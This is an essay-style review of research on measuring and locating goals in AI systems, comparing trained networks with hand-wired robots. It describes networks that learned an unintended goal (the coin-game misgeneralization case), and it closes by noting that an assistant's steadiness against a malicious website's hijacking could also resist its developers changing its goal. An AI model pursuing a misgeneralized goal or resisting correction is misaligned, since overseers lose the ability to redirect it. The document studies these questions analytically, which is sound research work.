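Matt MacDermott and colleagues' *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns Daniel Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming the system is trying to maximise a particular utility function. Suppose a mouse reaches a junction with cheese on the left. If it always goes left, assuming it wants cheese improves our predictions by one bit over a coin toss. If it goes left nine times in ten, the improvement is about 0.53 bits, and if it goes left half the time, there is none.

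Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such number can be an objective measure of the system. In one of their examples, a maze contains no cheese, so every route is equally good and the measure can't distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one that is wandering. The person hunting for a pin that isn't there was an earlier example of this problem. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that adjusting for ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, might deal with some examples of this kind.

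They think the harder problem is how precisely to describe the goal. A mouse that heads for cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Experiments can rule out some descriptions, as they could for the Moth, but there will always be finer ones that nobody has tested. A second mouse makes the calculation harder, because each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do. The amount of computation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit, though a quantity can exist even if calculating it takes a huge amount of computation.

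Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside. Two systems can pursue the same end by completely different mechanisms, so a detector trained on one may fail on another. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights, but the classifiers did no better than chance.

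We can infer little about the Sokoban network from that result. Bush and colleagues studied the changing activity inside one network, which doesn't require different networks to store things the same way. A network that sorts points into two groups also isn't pursuing anything in its surroundings, so there is little reason to look for a goal in its weights.

Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to put AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watch how goal-directed behaviour arises. They acknowledge the objection that people's uses of AI keep changing, so a simulation that is realistic now may not stay so.

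*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, is more optimistic. It argues that some mechanisms store and stabilise information about a goal, while other systems only appear to have one. It proposes tests that intervene in a system to tell the two apart, and covers systems ranging from simple physical ones to organisms and language models.

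Moving the fixed contact in a thermostat is a successful intervention of this kind, because it changes the end state without changing how the thermostat corrects its errors. A comparable intervention on the Sokoban network would have to make it push boxes somewhere other than the targets, on boards it had never seen, while still planning competently. The route experiments didn't include such an intervention.

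A failed intervention is harder to interpret. In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel describes a person's honesty as spread across their perception, habits and memories rather than stored in a single sentence in the head. If someone removed one piece of such a goal, the rest might regrow it. If trained networks can hold goals in this way, changing one layer could fail either because the network has no stored goal or because the goal is spread too widely. The single-layer tests on GPT-OSS-20B can't distinguish these possibilities.

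Rajcic and Søgaard are probably right that no single score can capture how goal-directed a system is in general, but we don't need such a score to intervene on a system. If changing a particular state reliably makes the system pursue a different end in many new situations, that is a fact about the system, even if people describe the end differently. It is also the fact an engineer most needs in order to redirect the system.

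### Where the comparison with simple robots fails

Brooks and his students wired their robots by hand. Jonathan Connell could explain why Herbert's arm moved when its wheels stopped because he had designed it to do so. Valentino Braitenberg argued that inventing a machine is easier than analysing one, but he was assuming that the inventor knows the wiring. Training removes that advantage because nobody sets the weights by hand. OpenAI can print every weight in GPT-OSS-20B, yet Arghal and colleagues had to train a second network to find out roughly where the model placed its goal.

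Unlike the random search in Ashby's homeostat, training keeps small improvements and builds on them. Networks score higher when they bring about certain outcomes, so goal-directed behaviour is much less surprising in a trained network than in a machine built from a handful of reflexes.

But a network may acquire a different goal from the one its trainers intended. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported training networks to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the networks usually ran to the right-hand end anyway. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward, so training hadn't distinguished them. The builder of a hand-wired robot could have checked its circuit to see which of the two the robot responded to.

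Another difference from the robots is that language models can take on a new goal with every instruction. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* points out that feedback explains how a system pursues an active target, but not how one of several possible targets becomes active. A thermostat has only one target, whereas GPT-OSS-20B had the goal square from its instructions and an attraction to keys that it had apparently picked up in training.

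*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a rating scale by Chiappetta and Mahari that takes this into account. A purely reactive system with no goal representation scores 0, as Herbert would. A system that can restate its goal but is easy to redirect scores 1, and one that sustains self-directed activity across different contexts scores 4. Chiappetta and Mahari intend the levels as thresholds for managing risk. Part of the rating depends on whether a system keeps to its goal when someone tries to divert it. That steadiness is useful when a malicious website tries to hijack an assistant, but could be dangerous if the assistant's developers needed to change its goal.
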